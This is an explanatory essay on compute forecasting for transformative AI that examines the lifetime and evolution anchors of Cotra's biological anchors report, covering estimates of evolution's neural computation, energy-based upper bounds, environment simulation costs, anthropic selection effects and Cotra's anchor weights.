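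The standard reply to the pre-training argument is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each storing two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. Only a fraction of it specifies anything about the brain. Even if all of it did, and the brain had only 1e14 synapses, there would be one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each, take up almost 500 times as much space as the genome.

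Evolution cannot have set the strengths of individual synapses the way pre-training sets a model's parameters. It could have supplied a general layout, rules for learning, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. People who favour the lifetime anchor are right that experience has to supply most of the detail.

However, a short set of instructions can take a very large amount of computation to find, so we can't use the genome's size to estimate how much computation it would take to find its contents. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 16 bytes, but guessing it might take 3e38 attempts. Finding a genome by natural selection is easier than guessing a key, because a partly successful genome still leaves descendants.

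Cotra looked for evidence on this in mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She calculated that if training needed only one hour of experience per byte of genome, a developer could spend $2 million to $3 million to produce a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build models that learn quickly, but by 2020 none could pick up a complex new skill in several minutes. She took this as substantial evidence that the search costs more than that. The evidence is weaker now that language models learn some new things from one example, although developers spent far more than $3 million to build them.

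Engineers may not need to repeat all of evolution's search. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* doubts that the brain's learning rule is the missing ingredient, because the biologically realistic rules that researchers have proposed don't beat the standard method on current chips. Innate rewards are a more plausible candidate. Agent57, a program with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari test set. A simple curiosity reward is easy to write by hand, but recreating drives that evolution tuned to particular surroundings might take a search that uses a lot of compute.

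A language model can acquire some useful starting structure with little training. Lee and colleagues (2026), also described in the essay, trained a model on about 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid before training it on ordinary text. It then learned up to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained from scratch, and did better than one that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. This gives the lifetime anchor some support, but a 1.6-fold speedup is small compared with the disputed 1,000-fold penalty.

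### Whether suitable data exist

A child gets the right kind of experience by growing up, but a developer has to collect or create it. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* notes that the lifetime anchor assumes the training environments for transformative AI will resemble those developers already use.

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. But children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much visual data as a large text corpus contained. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* revises this estimate using a much lower measured rate for the optic nerve, about 10 bits per second per fibre, and the larger corpora of 2026. It finds that by age 12 the eyes have delivered about 15 times as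 much information as the text contains.

Byrnes doubts that the volume of sensory data explains much. He believes that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are about as capable as everyone else except at tasks that require sight. Another reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says the data differ in kind, because people can seek out information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in pre-training mostly learns from material that others produced. Developers can supply more of this interactive experience, but this takes more computation. According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, simulation adds little computation compared with running the model, while self-play and training with several agents add more.

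Long tasks are the hardest to provide enough training for. The anchor's lifetime lasts a billion seconds, or 32 years, so a person gets at most 32 separate tries at anything that takes a year to judge. By Cotra's formula, a model with 1e12 parameters would need about 7e12 tries. People may need so few because skills they learn on short tasks carry over to long ones. In that case developers could train mostly on text and brief exercises, and the lifetime anchor would remain plausible. Another possible explanation is that natural selection had already tested their ancestors' long-range behaviour over millions of generations. The lifetime count would then leave out the part of the training that used the most computation.

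## Counting the computation of evolution

Cotra calculates the evolution anchor's total as the product of the time since the first neurons evolved, the number of animals alive at a typical moment, and the rate at which each animal's nervous system computes.

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The second and third figures describe nematodes, the small worms that are the most abundant animals on Earth. Together, these figures give her estimate of 1e25 FLOP/s for all animals. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so 1e4 FLOP/s allows a little over one operation per synapse per second.

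### Why worms stand in for all animals

The fact that most animals have tiny nervous systems doesn't by itself justify counting only nematodes, because one human brain, at 1e15 FLOP/s, does as much computation as 100 billion of them. Cotra therefore compared the totals, which are 1e25 FLOP/s for nematodes and 7e24 FLOP/s for 7 billion people. The totals are close because there are about 140 billion nematodes for every person.

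For most of those hundreds of millions of years, though, there were few people or none. Cotra thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems, such as nematodes, has probably stayed about the same throughout. If so, nematodes account for far more computation over the whole period than people do, so she treats the average ancestor as a nematode.

This comparison leaves out the animals in between. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere finds Cotra's assumption plausible at first sight but adds that he hasn't looked at the literature. Grilo (2025) collected figures in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* to compare animal welfare, but they also allow a rough test.

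| Animals | Number alive | Neurons each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 4.9e20 | 240 | 1.2e23 |
| Soil springtails | 3.2e18 | 6,000 | 1.9e22 |
| Soil mites | 6.3e18 | 2,750 | 1.7e22 |
| Soil ants | 5e16 | 250,000 | 1.3e22 |
| Soil termites | 1e17 | 100,000 | 1e22 |
| Wild fish | 1e15 | 10 million | 1e22 |
| Humans | 8.1e9 | 86 billion | 7e20 |
| Wild mammals | 3.2e11 | 200 million | 6e19 |

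Nematodes have about 60% of these neurons. The neuron counts for nematodes, springtails and mites are a chatbot's guesses, although the nematode count is close to the 302 neurons of an adult *C. elegans*.

But neurons don't all do the same amount of computation. At Cotra's rates, a worm neuron performs about 33 FLOP/s and a human neuron about 12,000. If the neurons of fish, ants, termites, mites and springtails are like a worm's, these animals add only 2e24 FLOP/s to her 1e25. If they are like ours, they add 8e26, and the evolution total rises to nearly 1e43. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and ants and termites have existed for only part of the period. Counting only worms could make the total too low by up to about two orders of magnitude, but not too high.

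### How uncertain each factor is

The length of time is the most certain of the three. Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago according to TimeTree, an online database of such splits. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounds down to 1e16, although she also describes the period as about a billion years. *The Use of Plant Growth-Promoting Bacteria to Prevent Nematode Damage to Plants*, a review of nematode pests, puts the age of nematodes at 500 million to one billion years. Across that range, the total changes by only a factor of two.

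For the population, Cotra used Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a web page that puts the number of nematodes at 1e20 to 1e22. Its author calls these figures his own amateur estimates, but they have since gained better support from *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, in which Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther report 4.4e20 nematodes in the world's surface soils. Geisen guesses that this layer holds 90% of soil nematodes, so Grilo puts the total in soil at 4.9e20. Nematodes on the seabed would add to that, so 1e21 looks about right for today. But a modern census can't show how many small animals were alive 500 million years ago, before there were land plants to help make soil.

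The rate per worm is the hardest figure to check. One guide is Carlsmith's range for the human brain, which works out to 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s per synapse. Applying it to the worm's 7,500 synapses gives 750 to 750,000 FLOP/s.

| Factor | Cotra's figure | Range | Evolution total if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1e16 seconds | 1.6e16 to 3.2e16 | 1.6e41 to 3.2e41 FLOP |
| Animals alive at once | 1e21 | 1e20 to 1e22 | 1e40 to 1e42 FLOP |
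| Rate per animal | 1e4 FLOP/s | 750 to 750,000 | 7.5e39 to 7.5e42 FLOP |

The total is about 1e39 FLOP with every factor at the bottom of its range and about 2e44 FLOP with every factor at the top. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but an error of one or two orders of magnitude in the total would not be surprising. Even 1e39 FLOP is 15 orders of magnitude above the lifetime count.

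Cotra used a distribution that allows for uncertainty in all three factors. She then widened it by about five more orders of magnitude, with a longer tail on the low side, because engineers might need much less computation than evolution did. The median stayed at about 1e41.

### An upper limit from sunlight

Some accounts give 1e45 FLOP for this anchor. That figure probably comes from the forecaster Ege Erdil, and it isn't Cotra's. Erdil offers it in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* as a safe upper bound on the computation that evolution performed. He treats the whole Earth as a computer and asks how much computation its energy supply could support, so he doesn't need to count animals.

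The conversion from energy to computation relies on the Landauer limit, the same minimum energy for erasing a bit that Sandberg used to cap the brain's computation. A bit can be either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the disorder lost from the bit has to turn up somewhere else, as heat. The minimum is

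energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The limit applies to cells as much as to chips, because it holds for any physical system that exchanges heat with its surroundings. In principle a computer could avoid the cost by never discarding information. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 3e-21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5e20 erasures, as *Bits per Joule*, an essay on LessWrong, works out.

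*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out Erdil's calculation. He starts from 4e24 joules a year, roughly the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun and later radiates away. Erasing a bit takes at least 3e-23 joules at 3 K, which is close to the temperature of deep space, so this energy would allow at most about 1e47 erasures a year. He then makes four corrections.

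| Correction | Reduction in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |

Together the corrections remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves between 1e34 and 1e37 FLOP a year. Erdil chooses 1e36, in the upper half of this range, which is sensible for an upper bound. Over a billion years, that comes to 1e45 FLOP.

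The third correction is the most disputed. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to Jacob Cannell, who had attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude away from the limit. Cannell argues that a synapse does something closer to multiplication than to flipping a switch, and that sending signals along wires uses most of the energy. When a commenter raised similar points under Erdil's post, Erdil agreed that the Landauer bound was very loose, but thought a loose bound was much easier to defend for a process that nobody understands well. He also said his 1e45 already allowed for the roughly five orders of magnitude in question.

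The energy estimate is four orders of magnitude above Cotra's count, but compatible with it. If a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, each FLOP uses 2e-14 joules, and Cotra's 1e25 FLOP/s would need 200 gigawatts, which is under two millionths of the power in Erdil's budget. He allows a hundredth to a thousandth of that power for evolution as a whole, and living things use most of their energy to grow, move and stay alive. The energy supply could easily have supported 1e41 FLOP of neural computation, but it could also have supported 1e43, so Erdil's argument helps exclude much larger totals without confirming Cotra's.

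The Earth's energy budget puts an upper bound on how much computation evolution performed. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that a computer might need more than that to reproduce evolution, because simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself does.

### The revised energy estimates

Ahuja and Schmidt thought 1e45 was too loose to be informative, so they started from the energy a person uses per FLOP instead of the theoretical minimum. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, estimates this in two ways. One divides the energy in a person's daily food by the FLOP the brain performs in a day. The other divides the brain's own energy use by its FLOP. A body runs on roughly 100 watts and a brain on roughly 20, so at 1e15 FLOP/s the two methods give about 1e-13 and 2e-14 joules per FLOP.

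They then apply these rates to all the energy that the Earth absorbs. They expect the result to be too high, since the average joule of sunlight surely supports less computation than a joule used by a human. About 29% of sunlight reflects back into space, and the atmosphere absorbs another 23%.

| Conversion | Lower estimate | Best guess | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6e35 FLOP | 6e41 | 6e46 |
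| Human body | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |
| Human brain | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |

The upper estimates of 2e40 and 6e40 are both within a factor of about six of Cotra's 1e41. Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that readers who accept the method could lower the anchor to about 2e40. A reader of their summary thought the approach would be an important robustness check if it worked as described.

The calculation probably doesn't work as described, because the published figures appear to cover one year rather than a billion. A billion years at 4e24 joules a year is 4e33 joules. At 2e-14 joules per FLOP, that is enough for 2e47 FLOP, far above anything in the bottom two rows. For the total to be only 6e40 FLOP, each FLOP would have to use about 7e-8 joules, and a 20-watt brain would then perform only 3e8 FLOP/s. At 2e-14 joules per FLOP, one year's energy is enough for 2e38 FLOP, close to the best guess of 9e37.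 The Landauer row also fits this reading, since its upper and lower estimates are close to Erdil's 1e47 erasures and 1e36 FLOP, which are both yearly figures. Ahuja and Schmidt did the work part-time over two months and posted it as a draft, with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked.

Multiplying the best guesses by a billion gives about 2e46 for the body and 9e46 for the brain. Erdil's correction for energy that doesn't go into evolution lowers these by two to three orders of magnitude, to roughly 2e43 to 9e44, which is close to his 1e45. This agreement is expected, because a brain that uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP is about 7 million times above the Landauer minimum for one bit, and his second and third corrections multiply to between 1 million and 100 million. On this reading, the human conversion supports Erdil's figure, and the match with 1e41 comes from comparing one year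 of sunlight with the whole history of animals.

Even if the published figures covered the whole period, the match would be weak evidence because it depends on choosing the upper estimates. The best guesses beside them are more than 1,000 times lower than Cotra's total, and the Landauer row alone spans 11 orders of magnitude. With ranges this wide, some figure was likely to be close to 1e41.

The two methods also share an input. Ahuja and Schmidt take the brain's FLOP/s from Carlsmith and note that the estimates he discusses range from 1e12 to 7e21. Cotra's worm rate depends on the same kind of reasoning about synapses. An error in the computation per synapse would shift both estimates by the same factor, because it would also change the number of FLOP that the energy method assigns to each joule a brain uses. Comparing the two estimates could reveal a mistake about the number of worms or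 the length of time, but not one about converting neural activity into FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt also doubted that the requirements could be so large, given that developers had achieved so much with far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP. The worms in Cotra's calculation perform that much computation in about two seconds.

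They were also unsure what should count as computation. The firing of neurons clearly processes information, but they couldn't decide whether the decay of dead matter or the loss of a gene from a population does. The Santa Fe Institute's *Thermodynamics computation* counts the chemical networks inside all living things. By that measure, the biosphere does orders of magnitude more computation per unit of energy than the supercomputers it was compared with. If the chemistry inside cells counts, the human brain may not do more computation per joule than other parts of nature, and Cotra's 1e41 covers only the part of evolution's computation that took place in neurons.

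## What the evolution count leaves out, and what it overcounts

Critics have proposed corrections to Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP in both directions, but as Ahuja and Schmidt note, they don't always say which quantity they are correcting. It could be the computation that evolution performed on the way to human intelligence, or the computation that engineers would need to run something like evolution on computers. Engineers would have to simulate things that nature already provided, such as a world for the animals to live in, but they could skip a great deal of computation that evolution wasted. A training requirement is an estimate of what engineers would need, so it should include the added simulation and leave out the waste.

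### The cost of a world

Sempere objects that computing how a neuron behaves requires computing what it is responding to. Training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, involves keeping track of the board as well as running the model. A rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings along with their nervous systems. Jennifer Lin, in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), adds that the animals would need simulated bodies to sense the world and act on it. She doesn't expect the technology to be an obstacle, but thinks the simulation could take up a significant fraction of the total computation.

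Estimates of the computation needed to simulate an environment vary enormously, mainly because they assume different amounts of detail. Simulating the neurons in Cotra's count takes 1e25 FLOP/s. The table shows how much computation various simulated worlds would add over the same 1e16 seconds.

| Simulated world | FLOP/s | Extra FLOP in total |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Minecraft world | 5e11 | 5e27 |
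| One atmosphere, on an older supercomputer | 4e13 | 4e29 |
| One atmosphere, on a modern weather supercomputer | 6e16 | 6e32 |
| A graphics card for each of 1e10 human-sized creatures | 5e24 | 5e40 |
| A weaker graphics card for each of 1e21 worms | 1e32 | 1e48 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 1e44 | 1e60 |

The Minecraft figure is Sempere's estimate of the computing power a home computer needs to run the game. Ahuja and Schmidt extended it over evolutionary time and did the same for a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere. They acknowledge that this overstates the computation needed for the atmosphere, because the supercomputer simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes and so wouldn't have to run for the whole period. At that speed, the simulation would take about 5e27 FLOP, no more than Minecraft. Even the modern £1.2 billion weather computer that Sempere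 mentions would add less than a hundred-millionth to the neuron total.

These figures are small because every creature shares a single coarse world. A weather model doesn't simulate details such as food or leaves to hide under, so it probably wouldn't select for much.

A commenter on Sempere's post estimated how detailed the simulated world could be without changing the answer. If the neurons need 1e25 FLOP/s, the total would still round to 1e25 with another 4e24 added. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5e14 square metres, the addition would provide nearly 1e10 FLOP/s per square metre. Each 10-by-10-metre square would get about 1e12, roughly what a high-end graphics card can do. Alternatively, the extra computation could go to the larger animals. One graphics card for each of 1e10 human-sized creatures, at 5e14 FLOP/s per card, would provide 5e24 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic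 surroundings. That is half of what the neurons need, and it would raise the total from 1e41 to 1.5e41 FLOP.

Sempere wasn't sure that the world divides up so neatly. Animals and objects move from one square to another, and even if the simulation concentrates its computation where the creatures are, the rest of the world still has to be consistent when they get there. The commenter also left out the worms because he thought they didn't matter much, but worms account for nearly all the neural computation in Cotra's count. If their evolution matters so little that they can do without a detailed world, it is hard to see why their neurons should make up most of the total.

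It seems reasonable to make the compute for simulating each animal's environment depend on how much the animal can perceive and do. A worm with 302 neurons can't make use of photorealistic surroundings, and giving every worm even a modest graphics card of 1e11 FLOP/s would add 1e48 FLOP.

Cotra's model assumes that running the environment takes little computation compared with running the system in training. This is clearly true for text, images and video, because the environment is just stored data. She was less sure about simulated worlds, but she believed that programs playing video games in 2020 used about as much computation as the games themselves. If that ratio held for evolution, simulating the environment would double the total to 2e41 FLOP. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, suggested that an extra 10% would be within the model's precision, an extra 100% concerning,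 a tenfold increase a mistake and a factor of 1e10 a disaster. The count is already uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so a doubling seems tolerable.

The figure of 1e60 comes from the blogger Meandering Moose, who thinks a true upper bound has to include the molecules, since DNA is what changes in evolution. He takes 1e10 people with 1e28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and think one FLOP per atom is far too low, because atoms interact and the compute needed to simulate them grows faster than their number. But they also doubt that every atom in every human was relevant to the development of intelligence.

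Sempere proposed settling the matter by finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could still produce intelligence, then estimating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first part and five on the second before giving up. They also noticed that success would have undermined the exercise. The evolution anchor appeals because it rests on a process that did produce intelligence, and a forecaster who substitutes a simpler imaginary world is guessing at what might have been enough.

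Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, think the environment most like nature is probably not the best one for evolving intelligence. An engineer could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and it might take much less computation to simulate than a realistic one. They also consider avoiding simulation by giving the evolving programs robot bodies in the real world. This would save computation but could take millions of years, because each generation would have to live at normal speed.

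Another commenter on Sempere's post raised a problem that would get worse over time. Cotra's requirement falls as algorithms improve, and she based the rate on progress in machine learning. Nothing suggests that programs for simulating physics improve at the same pace. Suppose that in 2020 simulating the neurons takes 1e41 FLOP and simulating the world takes 5e40, and that better learning algorithms halve the compute for the neurons every three years while the compute for the world stays the same. After 30 years the neurons need only 1e38 FLOP, but the total is still about 5e40, some 500 times more than a forecast based on neurons alone. The compute for simulating the world, which hardly matters in 2020, could therefore delay the date by decades. Cotra's spreadsheet allows a different rate of progress for each anchor, so a user could enter a slower one, but no one knows what the rate should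 be.

### Whether the Earth was lucky

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one life-bearing planet in a million. The inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had produced intelligence, just as we do. But an engineer who reran evolution once, using 1e41 FLOP, would almost certainly fail to produce it, and would need about a million reruns, or 1e47 FLOP, to have a good chance.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is subject to an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two extremes. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10^1000 does. Every civilisation in either universe finds that intelligence evolved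 on its own planet, so that fact alone doesn't seem to show which universe we live in.

Whether that is right depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Their example is a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

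One approach, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers. After heads everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The other approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

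The Self-Indication Assumption almost rules out the possibility that intelligence evolved here through extreme luck. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us as there would be if it were extremely hard to evolve, so the assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10^1000. Someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favours extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to settling an empirical question with so little regard for the evidence. The assumption also leaves room for intelligence to arise several orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, in which case replicating evolution could still take far more computation than the evolution count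 includes.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the biological evidence matters, and Shulman and Bostrom look for parts of the evolutionary record that the selection effect couldn't have distorted. Our existence guarantees that every necessary step happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice or in another branch of the evolutionary tree.

Octopuses are their best case. The last ancestor that humans share with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use independently of us. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. If it took extraordinary luck to get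 from a worm to an animal like this, we would not expect it to have happened several times on one planet.

This still doesn't rule out luck. In slides on the subject, Shulman gives three readings of the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from those early worms. There may be a hard step between a crow, octopus or chimpanzee and a human. Or the luck may have come earlier, if the worms happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes show how this could work, since they evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, but that is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have already driven many species to extinction, and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need.

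The timing of evolution provides a separate check. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to picking several locks by trial and error within an hour, when you hear only about the people who succeed. Suppose one lock normally takes an hour and another a million years. The rare people who open every lock in time spent about equally long on both, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next, so if a lot of time is left, there probably weren't many hard locks.

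If evolving intelligence requires n hard steps, each very unlikely to happen in the time available, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, intelligence arrived after four fifths of the period. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the fraction where it arrives at least this early is 0.8^n. That is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven, about 1% for twenty and 2e-10 for a hundred. So there may have been a few hard steps, but hundreds are very unlikely. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

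However, this limits only the number of hard steps. A single step could have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening on a given planet without affecting the timing we observe. Only the steps after the first neurons matter for the anchor, since a developer doesn't have to repeat the origin of life.

Erdil tried to quantify all this. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he started from Hanson's model of expanding civilisations, in which about one in 1e20 planets produces such a civilisation and the number of hard steps is about six (plausibly 3 to 12). Multiplying Cotra's total by 1e20 would give an infeasible 1e61 FLOP. But Erdil also used the machine-learning researcher John Schulman's (not Carl Shulman's) point that many separate short runs are far less useful than one long run of the same total length.

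Under the t^n rule, with six hard steps, a run that lasts ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed. Making up for odds of 1 in 1e20 would therefore take a run only about 2,000 times as long, which adds 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 20. With 12 steps it would add 1.7, and with three, 6.7. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 1e41 and 1e47 FLOP.

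Erdil also gave an argument for making no correction. If hard steps are evenly spaced on average, the last one should have happened around 300 million years ago, but he thinks the abilities relevant to general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years. In that case, ordinary evolution produced them without special luck. I am cautious about that conclusion, because steps that are evenly spaced on average can still include a recent one, and the step from ape to human is the one for which convergent evolution offers no evidence.

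### Designs that the methods of 2020 cannot express

More computation helps only if the space being searched contains what the developer is looking for. Cotra claimed that researchers could probably get a transformative model within a few years of trying by combining the architectures and algorithms of 2020 with an amount of computation between the lifetime and evolution totals. Lin doubts that the architectures of 2020 include anything like a brain.

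She lists several differences, which Ahuja and Schmidt quote. The brain's wiring is more complicated, and signals running backwards through it play a key part in some theories of intelligence. The rules for how its state changes over time also seem more complicated. And a brain's architecture can change during an animal's life, but developers usually fix a network's architecture before training starts. Evolution could vary all of these, and Lin says we don't know how to specify the space evolution was searching.

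She suggests basing the estimate on the search itself instead of on the animals. A researcher would define a space of designs large enough to contain the brains that evolution produced, then calculate how much computation various methods would need to find a generally intelligent one. Trying every design in turn would give an upper limit.

By a rough calculation, that method could test only a tiny fraction of possible designs. If testing one design takes a human lifetime of computation, 1e24 FLOP, then 1e41 FLOP is enough for 1e17 tests. Those tests could cover every combination of about 56 yes-or-no choices, but the human genome can encode 6 billion. Evolution couldn't have tried every possible genome either. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's estimate that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have ever lived, which is far too few.

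A search can succeed in a huge space if partly correct answers are better than wrong ones. Richard Dawkins's example is a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, typed at random with 27 keys. Getting the whole line right at once takes about 1e40 attempts on average. If each correct character stays in place once it turns up, the line takes about 750 keystrokes. Natural selection evidently had enough of this kind of guidance to reach the human brain. An engineer's space of designs might have more or less of it, and we can't infer which from the evolution count. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, reviews parallels between the circuits that natural selection and machine learning produce, and says it is mostly unknown how similar they are.

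So an engineer who tries to imitate evolution could search a narrow space built from familiar components, which takes little compute but may exclude any design that works. A space wide enough to be sure of including one may be too large to search even with 1e44 FLOP. A reader of *A review of the bio anchors report* described the disagreement as being about how likely it is that the brain depends on a special architecture of this sort. He put Lin's probability at about 50%, Cotra's at 10% and his own at no more than 5%, given the history of AI progress. Lin accepted the description. She added that people who think the probability is high may be basically unmoved by any FLOP calculation, and that she would like to see more work on estimating that probability.

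The main reply is that more computation may lead to new architectures. In comments that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, Carl Shulman and another reader argue that researchers find the best algorithms for a given level of computation fairly soon after they can afford that much. If so, a missing architecture would cause only a short delay. Lin, however, can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years. Her objection can't be measured in FLOP, as simulating a world can, because extra computation doesn't help if the right design is outside the space.

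### What natural selection wasted

The corrections so far all raise the total or leave it unchanged. The argument for lowering it is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, not intelligence itself. A cleverer animal often doesn't leave more, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection acts on traits other than intelligence, as when parasites and immune systems evolve against each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and can get stuck on designs that a person would see how to improve.

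Cotra made similar points. Worm populations grow to whatever size the soil can feed, so they are probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Developers can test for the behaviour they want and repeat the test, and they may not have to simulate a creature's whole life to find out how capable it is.

Shulman and Bostrom made their own count, starting from an estimate of 1e24 insect neurons alive at one time, which they raised to 1e25 to cover other animals. They estimated that running all of these neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, though their stated inputs appear to give 1e34 at the low end. Using 1e34, the total is 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP, and the low end is slightly above Cotra's figure. They thought that avoiding waste could reduce the total by many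 orders of magnitude, but found no basis for saying whether it would be 5, 10 or 25.

A saving of 5 orders of magnitude reduces Cotra's total to 1e36 FLOP, still far beyond any training run. A saving of 10 gives 1e31, close to what her formula gives for a brain-sized model with feedback every second. A saving of 25 gives 1e16, which a single V100 chip could do in under two minutes. A saving that large can't be right, because somebody would have stumbled on human-level AI long ago. The plausible savings still cover most of the distance between the evolution and lifetime anchors.

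Modern training also gets more information from each trial than evolution does. Whether an animal lives or dies provides very little information, and only about all its genes together. The standard training method for networks calculates which way to adjust every parameter, using about three times the computation of a single prediction. Finding these directions for GPT-3 by changing one parameter at a time would take 175 billion runs, or about 6e10 times as much computation as the standard method.

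This speedup hasn't been measured, and the real advantage is probably smaller. Evolution doesn't have to examine genes one by one, because a population tests many mutations at once and sexual reproduction brings the useful ones together. The method also works only where small changes in a parameter produce small, calculable changes in the result. Developers can use it to adjust the connections in a network, but they can't easily use it to find out whether a different learning rule or set of innate drives would have been better. Evolution's search included both, and developers still look for them largely by trial and error, with a training run for each trial.

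Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, regards evolutionary algorithms as inefficient, and in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he cuts the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. This leaves the anchor's central figure at 1e41 FLOP. If natural selection searches inefficiently, lowering that figure would be a more direct correction, but it would require the estimate of wasted effort that Shulman and Bostrom couldn't find.

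## Deciding whether each total is an estimate or a bound

A forecaster can treat the two totals as competing estimates of the compute that training would take, give each a probability and combine them, as Cotra's model does. The forecaster can also treat them as the ends of a range, with 1e24 FLOP as about the least that training could take and 1e41 FLOP as an amount that would probably be enough. Many defenders of Cotra's model argue as if it used the totals this way. The choice affects how a criticism changes the forecast. For example, if natural selection was very wasteful, 1e41 FLOP is a worse estimate of what engineers need but a safer upper bound.

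### Cotra's weights

For each anchor, the last column of the table gives the total weight Cotra assigned to that anchor and all those that require less compute. The lifetime median includes both of her adjustments.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | This anchor or a cheaper one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
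| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – |

An anchor's weight is the probability that the smallest amount of compute that would work, using the methods of 2020, is about what the anchor predicts, which differs from the probability that this amount would be enough. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's total or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's total or less would be. The evolution anchor's weight is the difference, 10%. It is low because she doubted that anyone would need that much compute, whereas the lifetime anchor's weight is low because she doubted that its total would be enough.

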